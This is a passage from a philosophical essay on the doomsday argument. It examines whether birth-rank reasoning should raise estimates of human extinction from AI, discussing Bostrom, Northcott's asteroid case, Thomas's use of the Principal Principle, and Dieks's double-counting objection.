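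Bostrom considered the question in an early mailing-list post, *Re: Leslie's "The End of the World"* (1998). If biological and postbiological minds share a reference class, as tall and short people do, finding oneself biological is evidence that postbiological minds do not vastly outnumber biological ones. He was unsure whether they share one, and suspected there might be a loophole if the two kinds of mind are fundamentally different. Neal's complaint that no observation could correct a choice of reference class is strong here. For a forecaster who expects every takeover to leave successors, a 5% estimate rises to 51% if the reference class excludes those successors and falls to about 0.001% if it includes them.

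Toby Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, includes machines in the reference class and concludes that we will probably never build a superintelligent one. He defines a superintelligent AI as one that exceeds the cleverest human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He argues that if we create one such AI, many will follow, and they will account for most of the conscious experience that ever occurs. A random sample of conscious experience would then almost certainly not be human. Since our experience is human, superintelligent AIs probably do not account for most conscious experience, which suggests that we will never create one.

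Pereira weights minds by how much conscious experience they have, instead of counting each as one. He does this because animals greatly outnumber humans, so a human would be a very atypical observer if a mouse counted equally. The weighting also matters for AI. Suppose a single superintelligence killed everyone and then ruled alone for a million years. If each mind counted as one, the superintelligence would add only one observer, and the update would favour that future as much as any other early extinction. On Pereira's weighting, it might have more experience than all humans together, in which case the update would count heavily against that future.

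Pereira's argument depends on the weighting, and he accepts that we don't yet know whether human minds contain enough experience to be typical even among animals. His conclusion also offers limited comfort, because he says the argument does not show what would prevent superintelligence. It might be much harder to build than people imagine, or we might destroy ourselves first. His conclusion would still hold if an AI well short of superintelligence helped someone make a lethal pathogen.

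Counting digital minds is difficult even for researchers who aren't concerned with birth rank. The expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked participants to consider only minds with at least roughly the welfare capacity of a typical human, meaning the capacity for their lives to go well or badly. This was to avoid complications from large populations of minds with much lower capacities. Its organisers also considered whether to specify where one digital mind ends and another begins. A forecaster who includes machines in her reference class can't set such cases aside as a survey can, because the update depends on N, the total number of members in that class.

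### Why forecasts from birth rank can look mild

Some published forecasts based on little more than birth rank and the number of births per year are far below 51%. *The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance of human extinction at 8% by 2100, 50% by 2919 and 95% by the year 19010. Simpson estimates a 13% chance by the end of the century, which he describes as a risk of about 0.2% a year. His median date for extinction is about 700 years from now.

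The two forecasts agree closely because both amount to Gott's rule with births in place of years. Under this rule, the chance that humanity ends within the next B births is B/(B + r), where r is the number of births so far. The LessWrong essay uses 118 billion births so far and 132 million a year, while Simpson assumes around 100 billion, with a wide margin of error, and 140 million a year.

Simpson reaches the formula by imagining many civilisations as urns of numbered balls. Someone pours all the balls together and draws one, numbered r. The ball is more likely to come from a large urn, but a ball from a large urn is less likely to have any given number, and these two effects cancel for the urn it came from. The draw is still evidence that urns are small on average, because very large urns would leave few balls numbered r in the mixture. With a standard family of size distributions and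 a prior that favours no particular scale for the smallest urn, he obtains a probability density of r/N² for the size N of our own civilisation. The chance that the final total exceeds ten times the births so far is then 10%.

An ordinary birth-rank update gives approximately the same density as Simpson's if the prior spreads probability evenly over orders of magnitude, up to some very large limit. Under that prior, a total between 118 billion and 1.18 trillion is as likely as one between 1.18 and 11.8 trillion. Multiplying by 1/N puts about nine-tenths of the probability on totals below 1.18 trillion, but most of those totals still allow humanity centuries or millennia. Extinction by 2050 requires a total of no more than 121 billion, which has only about a 2.5% chance under the formula.

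The dramatic versions of the argument consider only two possible totals for the number of people who will ever be born, and nothing in between. Andreas Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* uses 100 billion and 100 trillion, which have the same ratio as Bostrom's pair and likewise raise the probability of the smaller total from 5% to more than 98%. With only two totals, all the probability that the large one loses has to go to the small one. In the smoother version, most of it goes to totals a few times larger than the number of births so far.

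The update has a large effect even in these forecasts. If the even spread runs up to 10¹⁶, extinction by 2050 starts with a probability of only about 0.22%, and the update multiplies it by eleven, to 2.5%. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to extinction from AI around 2050, based on evidence about AI, and spreads the other 95% evenly over orders of magnitude from 121 billion to 10¹⁶. The update raises her 5% to 37%. The published forecasts are low mainly because their starting probabilities reflect no particular reason to expect extinction soon, so they should do little to reassure someone who has such a reason and accepts the update.

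The dates also depend on how many people are born each year. For a person living in 1965, the LessWrong essay assumes 60 billion births so far and 120 million a year, growing by 2% annually. The chance of extinction then reaches 50% by 2085 and 95% by 2230, because a growing population uses up the remaining births quickly. A future in which AI made it easy to create new people, perhaps by copying uploaded minds, would bring the dates forward in the same way if the copies counted as births. The essay mentions uploads, worthy AI successors and genetically engineered humans as ways human births might end without a bad outcome.

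A narrower reference class produces much earlier dates for doom. A commenter on the essay counts only people who think about this kind of reasoning, dates the first of them to about 1970, and gets a 50% chance of doom by 2082. *A Meta-Doomsday Argument* makes a similar case for counting only observers who know about the doomsday argument, and concludes that human extinction this century is highly probable. The essay's author replies to the commenter that the class is artificial and that people might lose interest in the subject. The commenter agrees that the class could end without extinction, which greatly weakens the forecast as evidence about AI.

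Simpson claims that his result holds even under the self-indication assumption (SIA), which normally cancels the doomsday shift. He argues that SIA favours a universe with more observers, but that those observers could live in many small civilisations just as well as in a few large ones. This works only if the total number of observers is independent of how large civilisations tend to be. If the number of civilisations is independent of their size instead, larger civilisations mean more observers, and SIA raises their probability by exactly the factor that updating on birth rank lowers it. The second assumption seems more natural, since the number of planets where intelligent life arises presumably does not depend on how long that life survives.

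*Universal Doomsday* (Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin, 2013) also assumes many civilisations, but sets SIA aside for its calculation. In its model, every civilisation is either short-lived or long-lived, and the long-lived ones grow R times larger. Both kinds have the same number of early members, so being early gives us no special reason to think that our own civilisation is short-lived. It does suggest that long-lived civilisations are rare, because otherwise most observers would live late in one. If every possible fraction of long-lived civilisations is equally likely beforehand, our civilisation's chance of being long-lived falls from 50% to roughly 1/ln R. When R is a million, that is about 7%, compared with one in a million in the traditional calculation.

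Even this milder result raises the chance of a short future from 50% to 93%. However, a short-lived civilisation in the model is one that never spreads beyond its planet, and it could still last for thousands of years, so 93% is not a forecast of extinction from AI by 2050. The result also depends heavily on the prior. Gerig and colleagues consider cases in which civilisations face about three threats on average and half survive each one. Our chance of long-term survival is about 2% if the prior makes a large number of threats very improbable, but about four in a million if the probability falls more slowly as the number of threats grows and R is a billion.

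Their model is also an exception to the rule that all early hazards gain equally. Suppose we knew that 99% of civilisations survive asteroid impacts but had no idea what fraction survive AI. Our early position would be evidence that few survive AI, but it would not change the known survival rate for asteroids. With R at a million, the chance of surviving AI would fall from 50% to about 7%, and the chance of surviving asteroids would stay at 99%. In this version of the argument, AI's share of the risk rises because we know so little about how dangerous it is.

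## Whether specific evidence about AI overrides the update

A forecaster who has studied AI for years may feel that a count of births can't add anything to what she knows. People who feel this way sometimes say that "the evidence swamps the prior", which can mean three different things. One is that reasoning from birth rank ignores what we know about the dangers. Another is that the evidence about AI is strong enough to outweigh the update, and a third is that this evidence fixes the chance of extinction and leaves nothing to adjust.

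### Whether the argument ignores what we know

Gott's rule leaves out relevant knowledge, as Bostrom's Stonehenge example showed. Gott accepted that better information should replace his rule, and he recommended the rule for cases such as the human race, for which there is no record of comparable lifetimes. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, replies that we usually have some relevant record. The Soviet Union was about 50 years old in 1969, when Gott applied his rule to it, and the rule gave it one chance in forty of lasting another 1,950 years. Sober doubts that anywhere near one in forty repressive regimes of that age last so long. Where data are missing, he expects most biologists to say that we should collect some.

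The Carter-Leslie version uses the forecaster's own estimate as its prior, so everything she knows about AI still counts. Sober warns that evidence can strongly favour a hypothesis and still leave it improbable. If gremlins were bowling in his attic, he would certainly hear noises, but hearing noises does not make him believe in gremlins. Early extinction would stay improbable after the update if the evidence about AI had already made it improbable enough.

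Mark Greenberg objected in *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, in the London Review of Books, that the argument does not depend on anything specific to our present situation and would give the same conclusion at any point in human history. This fairly describes the 1/N rule, but the final probability also depends on the prior. Someone in 1700 who put the chance of extinction within a century at one in a million would have ended with a far lower probability than someone today who starts at 3% and applies the same factor.

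*The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, a forum post, makes the complaint in another way. It argues that people get odd results when they reason without using everything they know, including when they are living. On this view, we should not be surprised to live before any settlement of the galaxy, because we already know that we do. However, the birth-rank update does use the fact that we live now. As with Bostrom's man with amnesia, we imagine not knowing it only to ask how probable it was on each hypothesis. Sober rejects Leslie's assumption that we resemble random draws, but that is an objection to the self-sampling assumption (SSA), and it would be just as strong or weak if we knew nothing about AI.

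### Whether the evidence outweighs the update

Suppose birth rank favours extinction over survival by 1,000 to 1. A forecaster who starts with a 3% probability of extinction then ends at about 97%. To return to 3%, she would need new evidence that favours survival by 1,000 to 1. By itself, that evidence would cut her original 3% to about 0.003%.

The evidence she already has cannot override the update, because her 3% reflects it. Suppose she thought extinction and survival equally likely before she looked at any evidence about AI, and that evidence then lowered her estimate of extinction to 3%. The evidence therefore favours survival by about 32 to 1. Combining it with the doomsday argument's factor of 1,000 towards extinction, in either order, gives odds of about 31 to 1 for extinction, which is again a probability of 97%.

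The number of studies she has read does not matter either. If 100 independent studies double the odds of extinction and another 100 halve them, their combined Bayes factor is 1. Ten independent findings that each double the odds of survival would have a larger effect, because together they favour survival by 1,024 to 1. Weaker evidence can offset a smaller update. In the earlier example with three possible futures, the Bayes factor was about 20, so evidence favouring survival by about 20 to 1 would have been enough.

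One rough test of whether the public evidence about AI is this strong is whether informed people agree about the risk. Evidence that swamps people's priors also brings them into agreement, as a thousand tosses would for two people who had disagreed about whether a coin was biased. Informed estimates of extinction from AI still range from about 3% to about 50%, a 32-fold difference in odds. The spread reflects disagreement about what the evidence means as well as different starting assumptions. A comment under *The Meta-Anthropic Argument* attributes it to temperament alone, on the grounds that nobody knows the answer and so people report their starting assumptions. Since the evidence has not closed this gap, it would be rash to assume that it outweighs a factor of 1,000.

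### Northcott's asteroid

Northcott thinks that specific evidence can override the update without outweighing it. He calls this trumping, meaning that the evidence sets a probability outright, whatever it was before. In his example, astronomers discover a large asteroid that could hit Earth in a few days. Their measurements put the probability of impact at 0.5, and no expert disputes the figure. An impact would kill everyone, and nobody can prevent it.

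The probability that humanity ends within days, which Northcott calls Doom-Now, is therefore 0.5, plus a tiny amount for other causes. Last week's estimates are now irrelevant. If a few more hours of observation raise the figure to 0.75, that likewise replaces the 0.5. A defender of the doomsday argument must either adjust the astronomers' figure or accept it unchanged, and Northcott argues that either choice defeats the argument.

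Adjusting the figure means contradicting the astronomers. Northcott adds a second asteroid, which has a probability of 0.5 of hitting Mars. That collision would hardly affect humanity, so the doomsday argument does not change its probability. Anyone who accepts the argument must then give different probabilities to two collisions for which the physical evidence is identical. Northcott next imagines a device that destroys Earth if a quantum event comes out Up and spares it if the event comes out Down. Under well-confirmed physical law, each result has a probability of 0.5. Northcott says that adjusting the probability of doom here amounts to believing in miracles, because it also means adjusting the probability of Up, which contradicts that law.

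A defender who prefers to leave the figure alone can offer a calculation:

P(Doom-Now | asteroid seen) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × P(Doom-Now before the sighting).

If the asteroid hits, doom is certain. If it misses, the probability of doom returns to its earlier value, which already took birth rank into account. That value was very small, so the total probability of doom is just over 0.5, in agreement with the astronomers' estimate. Northcott replies that the doomsday argument was interesting only as a reason to revise estimates based on evidence, and that it is irrelevant if it leaves them unchanged.

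To work out which choice a defender should make, Northcott treats the astronomers' figure and the doomsday argument's figure as independent estimates. He combines them by inverse-variance weighting, which gives more weight to the less uncertain estimate. The astronomers' estimate is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.001. If the doomsday argument's estimate is 0.001 with the same standard deviation, the two count equally and the result is about 0.25, a large adjustment. If its standard deviation is 0.1 instead, the astronomers' estimate gets 10,000 times the weight and the result is 0.4999501, almost no adjustment. Northcott thinks the second case is closer to the truth, because the doomsday argument's estimate depends on disputed matters such as the reference class and future population growth.

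Northcott rejects both results and thinks the right answer is the astronomers' 0.5, regardless of the weights. In his view, the precision of their figure only makes this easy to see, so the same holds if they are less sure of it but 0.5 is still their best estimate. Someone who has seen only ten tosses of a coin knows less about its bias than someone who has seen a hundred, but has no better reason to depart from what the tosses suggest. Northcott sees no point between the asteroid case and ordinary forecasts of human survival at which departing from the evidence becomes acceptable. By this reasoning, a forecaster whose evidence about AI gives 3% should stay at 3%, however uncertain that figure is.

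### Which way the update pushes

Northcott argues that the doomsday argument lowers the probability of impact. He grants that the argument makes the number of humans born so far the single most likely final total. But the average total it implies is much larger, so he concludes that it does not favour Doom-Now.

The birth-rank update has the opposite effect, because an impact would leave the smallest possible total number of births. Sober notes that the sooner doomsday comes, the higher its likelihood. If a miss would let humanity last ten thousand more years on Earth, for a total of 1.118 trillion births, the Bayes factor is about 9.5 and the probability of impact rises from 50% to about 90%.

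Northcott mistakenly treats the doomsday argument as a rival forecast. The Carter-Leslie version only adjusts the astronomers' 50% figure and makes no forecast of its own. By contrast, a forecast from birth rank alone, using Gott's rule applied to births, gives humanity about a 0.002% chance of ending in any particular week. A compromise between that figure and the astronomers' 50% would be below 50%.

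The objection still holds after this correction. A believer must now assign a 90% probability to the asteroid hitting Earth but only 50% to a hit by the one near Mars. She must also be about 90% confident that the quantum event will come out Up. If engineers rewired the device so that Down destroyed Earth, she would have to expect Down instead, although nothing about the event had changed. This is at least as hard to accept as Northcott's version.

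The calculation that matched the astronomers' estimate keeps the probability of impact at 0.5 and uses birth rank only to update the probabilities of what happens after a miss. But our birth rank is 9.5 times as probable if the asteroid hits as it is if it misses, so someone who accepts the update cannot keep the probability of impact fixed. Northcott's dilemma then becomes a single objection, that the doomsday argument requires us to disbelieve well-established chances.

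### Whether uncertainty makes a difference

Inverse-variance weighting is a sound way to combine two independent, unbiased measurements of the same quantity, such as two opinion polls, but not a prior with a likelihood. Birth rank supplies a Bayes factor, which multiplies the prior odds of extinction. It is not a second estimate of the probability of extinction to be averaged with the first.

The variance of the astronomers' estimate also has no effect on the update. Suppose they think the chance of impact is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Their overall probability of impact is still 50%, and the update still raises it to about 90%, because the Bayes factor depends only on how many people will ever live if the asteroid hits and if it misses.

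Northcott is right that new evidence should change a precise estimate little, but this applies only to evidence about the chance itself. If you are sure that a coin is fair, seeing it land heads will not change what you expect of the next toss. But if a friend sees the next toss and reports heads, and such a report is nine times as likely when the coin has landed heads as when it has landed tails, you should be 90% confident of heads, however sure you are that the coin is fair. The doomsday argument uses birth rank in the same way, as evidence about which outcome occurs. How certain you are of the chance does not by itself determine whether evidence of that kind should change your estimate.

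Northcott's claim about continuity is therefore correct, but it can support either side. If birth rank should not change the astronomers' 50%, vagueness alone gives no reason to let it change an estimate of AI risk. But someone convinced that birth rank should change an estimate of AI risk can consistently conclude that it should change the 50% too. The question is whether that conclusion is too implausible to accept.

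Northcott thinks the doomsday argument can avoid his objection in one way. Leslie starts with an estimate based on empirical evidence and then adjusts it for birth rank. If birth rank instead sets a person's prior before she considers any empirical evidence, it no longer overrules an estimate that rests on evidence. Northcott accepts that the order makes no numerical difference but thinks it matters philosophically. That is difficult to defend, because the order in which someone reaches a probability can hardly determine whether it is reasonable or a belief in miracles.

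Even with this escape, he suspects that evidence has long since overwhelmed the influence of birth rank. We know about human evolution, the frequency of asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, and the prospects for settling other planets, and an estimate based on all this may have very low variance. He admits that this suspicion is hard to prove or disprove. But only evidence that favours survival by a large factor could cancel the update, so low variance is again the wrong test. The long record of natural hazards may provide such evidence about asteroids, but it provides very little about AI.

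### Known chances

Northcott's asteroid and quantum device examples rely on a principle that philosophers have studied independently of the doomsday argument. The philosopher David Lewis named it the Principal Principle in 1980. Under this principle, someone who knows the objective chance of an event, and has no special information about how it turns out, should be that confident that it will happen. For example, someone who knows that a coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads should be 50% confident of heads, unless they have glimpsed the coin after it landed. Lewis called such special information inadmissible evidence. The doomsday argument can justify departing from a known chance only if birth rank is also inadmissible evidence.

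The shooting room puzzle tests whether specific evidence overrides this kind of update. In the usual version, a group of people enter a room and a gunman rolls two dice. On a double six, he shoots everyone in the room. Otherwise they go free, a group ten times as large comes in, and he rolls again. The last group is so large that about 90% of all the people who ever enter die. Someone in the room who treats herself as a random draw from everyone who ever enters would put her chance of dying at about 90%, but based on the dice it is only 1 in 36.

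In *Doomsday argument & Shooting Room*, a 1996 message to a mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson accepts the figure of one in 36. He calls the case an explicit counterexample to the doomsday argument because it shows that a person could know things that would make the argument irrelevant to her. He reports that Leslie agreed but denied that we know any such thing about the human future. Leslie thought the case was an exception because the fall of the dice is not determined in advance, and Hanson thought Leslie was confused about this.

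Leslie's view of the dice fits his concession that indeterminism weakens the doomsday argument. According to the summary of Leslie (1997), *Observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument*, it does so because an indeterministic world has no suitably guaranteed fact about how many humans will ever have existed. He still accepts some shift because the argument is still a reason for caution about believing that a long future "is as good as determined". Someone who believes this is committed to a settled total, which would make her an extraordinarily early human. Her birth rank is therefore evidence against her belief, even if we cannot use it to predict how an open future will turn out.

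Determinism may not be what matters. Northcott's asteroid already has a definite path, and the astronomers give a probability of 0.5 only because their measurements are imprecise. Leslie's concession would therefore leave the probability for the quantum device unchanged but not the one for the asteroid, although overruling the astronomers seems almost as strange as overruling physics. *The Meta-Anthropic Argument* goes further than Leslie and claims that a random draw from all humans makes no sense until humanity is extinct. A commenter replies that if everyone who ever lives said "I am in the final 95% of humans to be born", 95% of them would be right. That would be true whether the total was already settled or still depended on chance.

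*Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (Bostrom 1996) describes a case in which the known chance seems clearly right. Three tall buildings each contain 100 sleeping people, one on each floor, and a fourth contains only three people, on its lowest three floors. A four-sided die selects one building, and everyone in it wakes up. You wake on the second floor. The die had a 75% chance of selecting a full building. Doomsday-style reasoning lowers this to 8%, because everyone in the nearly empty building is on the lowest three floors, compared with only 3% of the people in a full one.

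Bostrom argues that you should say 75%. If experimenters ran the test four times and the die selected each building once, twelve people would wake on the lowest three floors, and nine of them would be in full buildings. By Bostrom's account, Leslie agreed about a long series of trials but thought a different principle applied to a single trial. Bostrom answered that the relevant factor is how many people exist whatever the die selects, not how many trials there are, and that an experiment on Earth takes place among billions of people. The known chance is therefore right in any experiment people could carry out. Birth rank could override it only for humanity as a whole, and only if there are no other intelligent species, which is a case nobody can test.

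### How Thomas uses the principle against the argument

In *Doomsday and objective chance* (2021), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas uses the Principal Principle to reply to the doomsday argument. Thomas considers a case in which humanity has a 1/2 chance of dying out early, after 100 billion people have lived, and a 1/2 chance of lasting until 100 quadrillion have lived. You learn that you are the 70 billionth person. The doomsday argument starts from even odds, and your birth rank then favours early extinction by a million to one.

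Thomas objects to the assumption that the odds of early extinction are even before you learn your birth rank. They are even only if the Principal Principle, the rule that confidence should match known chances, applies to someone who has no idea who she is or when she lives. People who apply the principle to a coin know who and where they are, and they are still 50% confident of heads. Thomas therefore reformulates the principle so that it applies to people whose evidence picks out their own place in the world. Under this version, you should be 50% confident of early extinction after you learn that you are the 70 billionth person, because only then does your evidence pick out your place.

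So before learning your rank, you should have favoured a long future by about a million to one. Thomas admits that this is "ridiculously" confident. But he points out that you would have been in a ridiculous position, with essentially no information about who you were, and that surprising results there should not worry us too much.

He derives a general formula that also covers such positions. Given the chances, one's confidence in being an F, if one knows only that one is a G, should be

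(expected number of Gs that are F) ÷ (expected number of Gs).

Thomas illustrates this with the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her on Monday only. On tails they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. The expected number of awakenings is 1.5, and the expected number that follow heads is 0.5, so when she wakes, her confidence in heads should be 1/3. If she then learns that it is Monday, her confidence should rise to 1/2, which is the chance of heads. In the doomsday case, learning one's birth rank likewise returns one's confidence to the chance.

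This cancels the update just as the self-indication assumption (SIA) does, but Thomas does not have to claim that one's existence is evidence for a large population, which he thinks is poorly motivated. His formula also doesn't need a choice of reference class. A defender of the doomsday argument could reply that birth rank is inadmissible evidence, much as Lewis said of what Sleeping Beauty learns when she is told that it is Monday. Thomas answers that Lewis's claim is hard to justify independently, because knowing that it is Monday is so similar to the ordinary knowledge of the date that she had on Sunday.

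The theory has a troubling consequence, which Thomas says he has to accept. Suppose the long future consists of a million distant copies of each of the 100 billion people who would live in the short one, all with the same experiences. No evidence could then tell you which copy you were, so your evidence would not pick out one place in the world. Under the formula, you would be extremely confident of the long future, even though its chance was 1/2. This is less troubling for a forecast about AI, because the people who would live after a successful transition to advanced AI would not normally share our experiences.

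### What this means for an estimate of AI risk

Nobody can give a chance of extinction from AI as astronomers can for the asteroid, so the simplest form of trumping does not apply. But a forecaster may believe that an objective chance exists without knowing what it is, and Thomas's formula then limits how much birth rank can change her estimate.

Suppose she thinks the chance of extinction from AI is either 1% or 30%, and considers the two equally likely, so her estimate is 15.5%. Suppose also that there will be 121 billion births in total if humanity goes extinct this way and 10¹⁶ if it survives. The ordinary birth-rank update raises her estimate to more than 99.9%. If she accepts Thomas's principle, however, she must be 1% confident of extinction if the chance is 1%, and 30% confident if it is 30%, even after taking her birth rank into account, so her estimate cannot rise above 30%.

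Her birth rank can still change how likely she thinks each chance of extinction is. The formula gives the probability of having her rank as one divided by the expected number of people, which is about 0.99 × 10¹⁶ if the chance of extinction is 1% and 0.70 × 10¹⁶ if it is 30%. Her rank therefore favours the higher chance by a factor of about 1.4, and her estimate rises from 15.5% to 18%. If she also accepts SIA when comparing the two chances, her estimate stays at 15.5%.

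The limit fails if she thinks extinction might already be unavoidable. Suppose she gives that possibility 1% and divides the rest equally between the two chances. If extinction is unavoidable, the expected number of people is only 121 billion, so her birth rank raises the probability of that possibility from 1% to more than 99%. Leslie's concession similarly weakens the update for events that are still open, but not for facts that are settled but unknown.

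AI risk probably depends both on facts that are already settled and on outcomes that are still open. It may already be settled whether current training methods can produce superhuman systems that people can control. It may still be open whether governments will slow development if those methods fail. Leslie's concession therefore weakens the update less for a forecaster whose worry is mainly technical than for one who worries about political decisions. Thomas uses a broader notion of chance, on which a coin toss has a chance of 1/2 even in a deterministic world, as long as we describe the toss only in ordinary terms. But he agrees that talk of chances can be out of place when comparing scientific theories, and the claim that a training method is safe resembles a scientific theory more than a coin toss.

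The wide disagreement about AI might suggest that there is no definite probability to update. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, proposes that someone in this position should hold a set of probabilities instead of one, so that her beliefs are no more precise than her evidence. He uses this mainly against Gott's version, which derives a forecast from ignorance. It is a much weaker objection to the Carter-Leslie version, because she would still use Bayes' theorem to update every probability in the set on new evidence. With a Bayes factor of 20, a range of 3% to 50% becomes 38% to 95%.

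Thomas has a reply that does not require chances. A person can judge two outcomes equally likely while taking her place in history for granted, or as if she had no idea who she was or when she lived. The doomsday argument needs the second kind of judgment, which people hardly ever make. They might try to judge what is plausible by imagining what an angel in heaven would expect before looking out at the universe, but even the angel knows where he is. If a forecaster's 3% takes for granted that she lives now, Thomas holds that her birth rank gives her no reason to raise it. The philosopher Dennis Dieks (2007) reaches a similar conclusion by considering people who forget the date. Their probabilities should change drastically, then change back when they learn the date again. The doomsday argument describes the second change, but in his view we can learn what the probabilities should be only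 from experience.

This objection best protects an estimate of AI risk from the doomsday argument, because it applies whether or not the outcome is already determined and whether or not anyone knows its probability. It depends on the claim that an ordinary estimate already takes our place in history into account.

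## How the same evidence can be counted twice

If an estimate of AI risk already takes our place in history into account, applying the birth-rank update to it counts the same fact twice. Bayes' theorem shows how often birth rank should enter. Let N be the total number of humans who will ever live, E the evidence about AI and other dangers, and r our birth rank. Then

P(N | E, r) ∝ P(N) × P(E | N) × P(r | N, E).

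Multiplying the first two terms and rescaling gives the hazard-based probability of each total. The third term accounts for birth rank, r. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with all humans as the reference class, this term is 1/N for any total N of at least r and zero for any smaller total.

Once she has used r as evidence, its probability is 1 whatever N is, so using it again should change nothing. Likewise, the man with the two urns would get no new evidence from looking again at ball number 7 in his hand, though he would if he put it back, drew again from the same urn and got number 7 a second time.

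Leslie's move from 5% to 40%, which implies a Bayes factor of about 12.7, shows how large the error can be. A reader who took the 40% as a starting estimate and applied the same factor would reach 89%, and applying it a third time would give 99%. An AI forecaster who started at 3% would reach 28% after one update and 83% after two. It is easy to repeat the update by accident if the first one is hidden in one's habits of judgment or in a figure borrowed from somebody else.

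### Whether ordinary forecasts already include the date

Dieks (2001), in *The Probability of Doom*, calls the doomsday argument "formally valid, but ineffective", because it only relates the probability of extinction before one considers the date to the probability afterwards, without determining either. Suppose that learning her birth rank has to multiply a forecaster's odds of extinction by ten. She can raise her present odds tenfold, or she can equally well leave them alone and conclude that they should have been ten times lower without her birth rank. This objection does not depend on the self-indication assumption (SIA), although Olum credits Dieks, who first replied to the doomsday argument in 1992, with the idea behind it.

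Dieks (2007), in *Reasoning about the future*, gives a reason against using the doomsday argument to raise estimates of extinction risk. He argues that we can use scientific probabilities for prediction only because we know when we live relative to the events in question. For example, a geologist might give a volcano a 10% chance of erupting between 2026 and 2076. Villagers who know that it is 2026 can use this forecast, but a villager who had lost track of the date could not tell whether any eruption was still to come. If forecasts of extinction depend on the date in the same way, forecasters have already taken the date into account, so it is not new evidence.

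Leslie and Bostrom answer that the starting probability must leave out one's own birth rank, as in the story of the man with amnesia. Bostrom wrote in 1996 that although we knew the date all along, what matters is "whether you have taken it fully into account", and people who had never heard of the argument presumably had not. On this view, a forecaster uses the date to look up the dangers of her time, but she never asks how probable her own birth rank is given each possible total number of humans.

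In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom tries to convince someone that her estimate of extinction leaves something out. He splits her information into her birth rank and everything else, then asks what she should have believed with everything else alone, and how probable each rank would then have been. If she gives her ordinary estimate of extinction for the first and 1/N for the second, where N is the total number of humans who will ever live, Bayes' theorem commits her to a higher estimate once she adds her rank. But the imagined situation has to meet three conditions: she doesn't know her birth rank in it, she now thinks the probabilities used in the doomsday argument would be rational there, and adding her birth rank restores the relevant information she has today.

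Bostrom admits that it is unclear whether anyone can describe such a situation. In one attempt he considers, scientists first find evidence that humanity is one of a million intelligent species. A sceptic then no longer knows her rank among all observers and might agree to treat every rank as equally likely. Later evidence shows that humans are alone, which seems to commit her to the doomsday update. The attempt fails because she always knew her approximate rank among humans, so she can refuse to treat every rank within her own species as equally likely and thereby avoid the update. Bostrom leaves the matter unresolved and accepts that doubters may still rely on it.

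Dieks's objection concerns the second condition, since he denies that the ordinary estimate would be rational for someone who did not know the date. Bostrom (2002) does little to answer this in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*. He says that the right prior is the one used by people who do not believe in the argument, and that it should come from an empirical assessment of the threats to survival. But those people know the date, so if Dieks is right, their estimate is already a posterior, and using it as the prior counts the date twice.

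Bostrom replies to Dieks in the notes to an online *Preprint archive*. He grants that one can adjust the priors so that the posteriors come out normal. But the adjusted priors then have to agree with SIA, so he calls Dieks a "closet supporter" of it who must face the presumptuous philosopher problem. Bostrom is right about the arithmetic, but Dieks has different reasons for his priors. Dieks starts from the estimate that experience supports today and works back to what someone who didn't know the date should think. He does not claim that existing is evidence for a crowded world. A cosmologist who worked back in this way from even odds between two theories would still have even odds today, so it is not obvious that Dieks's reasoning leads to the philosopher's trillion-to-one confidence.

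Bostrom himself also thinks the ordinary estimate needs no adjustment if we know that a million civilisations each produce 200 billion people in total and another million each produce 200 trillion. If ordinary evidence about dangers gives a 5% chance that ours is one of the small ones, taking into account that most people live in large civilisations lowers that chance to about 0.005%. Finding that we are among the first 200 billion people in our own civilisation then raises it back to 5%. Using only our early position would instead raise the 5% to 98%. In his 1996 paper, Bostrom similarly warned against using SIA without birth rank or, if SIA is true, birth rank without SIA. He compared it to crossing a street, where one is safe on either side but not in the middle.

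### A forecast made in 2026

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%. For simplicity, assume that the only alternative to extinction is ten thousand more years on Earth, so that her birth rank favours extinction by about 9 to 1. If her 3% doesn't take her place in history into account, she should raise it to 22%. If it already does, she should stay at 3%. Dieks would say that, in this second case, she should have given only about 0.3% if she hadn't known when she lived.

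Her working suggests that she had already taken the date into account in the 3%. She used what AI systems could do in 2026 and the 74 years remaining to judge how likely developers are to build superhuman AI before 2100. She did not allow for the possibility that she was living in 2300, with the question settled long ago.

Bostrom could reply that the forecaster can know all about AI in 2026 without knowing that she lives then. She might be in a room without a calendar, reading a history of the world that stops in 2026. She could estimate the probability of each of the same steps, multiply them to get 3%, and then move to 22% when she learns the date. But it is hard to say whether 3% would be a reasonable estimate for her. She might be living centuries after 2100, and on Dieks's view her estimate should be far lower as long as that is possible. Bostrom warns that there are many ways of not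 knowing something. A person who does not know whether there have ever been clouds might never have been outdoors, or might have seen clouds and suspected that they were cotton candy. It is unclear what such a person should believe about anything else, and the same is true of a forecaster who knows the state of AI in 2026 but not her own century.

The forecaster's good record on questions such as elections and product launches does not show whether her probability of extinction already takes birth rank into account. If events to which she gives 3% happen about 3% of the time, her probabilities are reliable for someone who knows the date. But elections and product launches hardly affect how many people will ever live, so her probabilities for them would be the same with or without birth rank.

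The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a case in which the ordinary estimate is much clearer. A device similar to Northcott's destroys all humans if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and ensures their survival for millions of years if it is odd. Nobody has been able to measure the digit. It seems reasonable to be 50% confident that it is even, but the birth-rank update makes this almost certain, which Schwarz says seems unreasonable. Leslie's exception for events that are not yet determined does not apply, because the digit already has a value.

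People who say 50% about the digit know that they live early in human history if the device spares them, and they would not accept this as evidence about the constant. The forecaster's 3% is most naturally read the same way, as an estimate that already takes her place in history into account. She could produce an estimate that leaves it out, for instance by starting from a general view of how many people a technological species produces before it dies out, and the update would then be legitimate under SSA. A forecaster who has only answered a question about the next 74 years has not done this.

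### Estimates taken from other people

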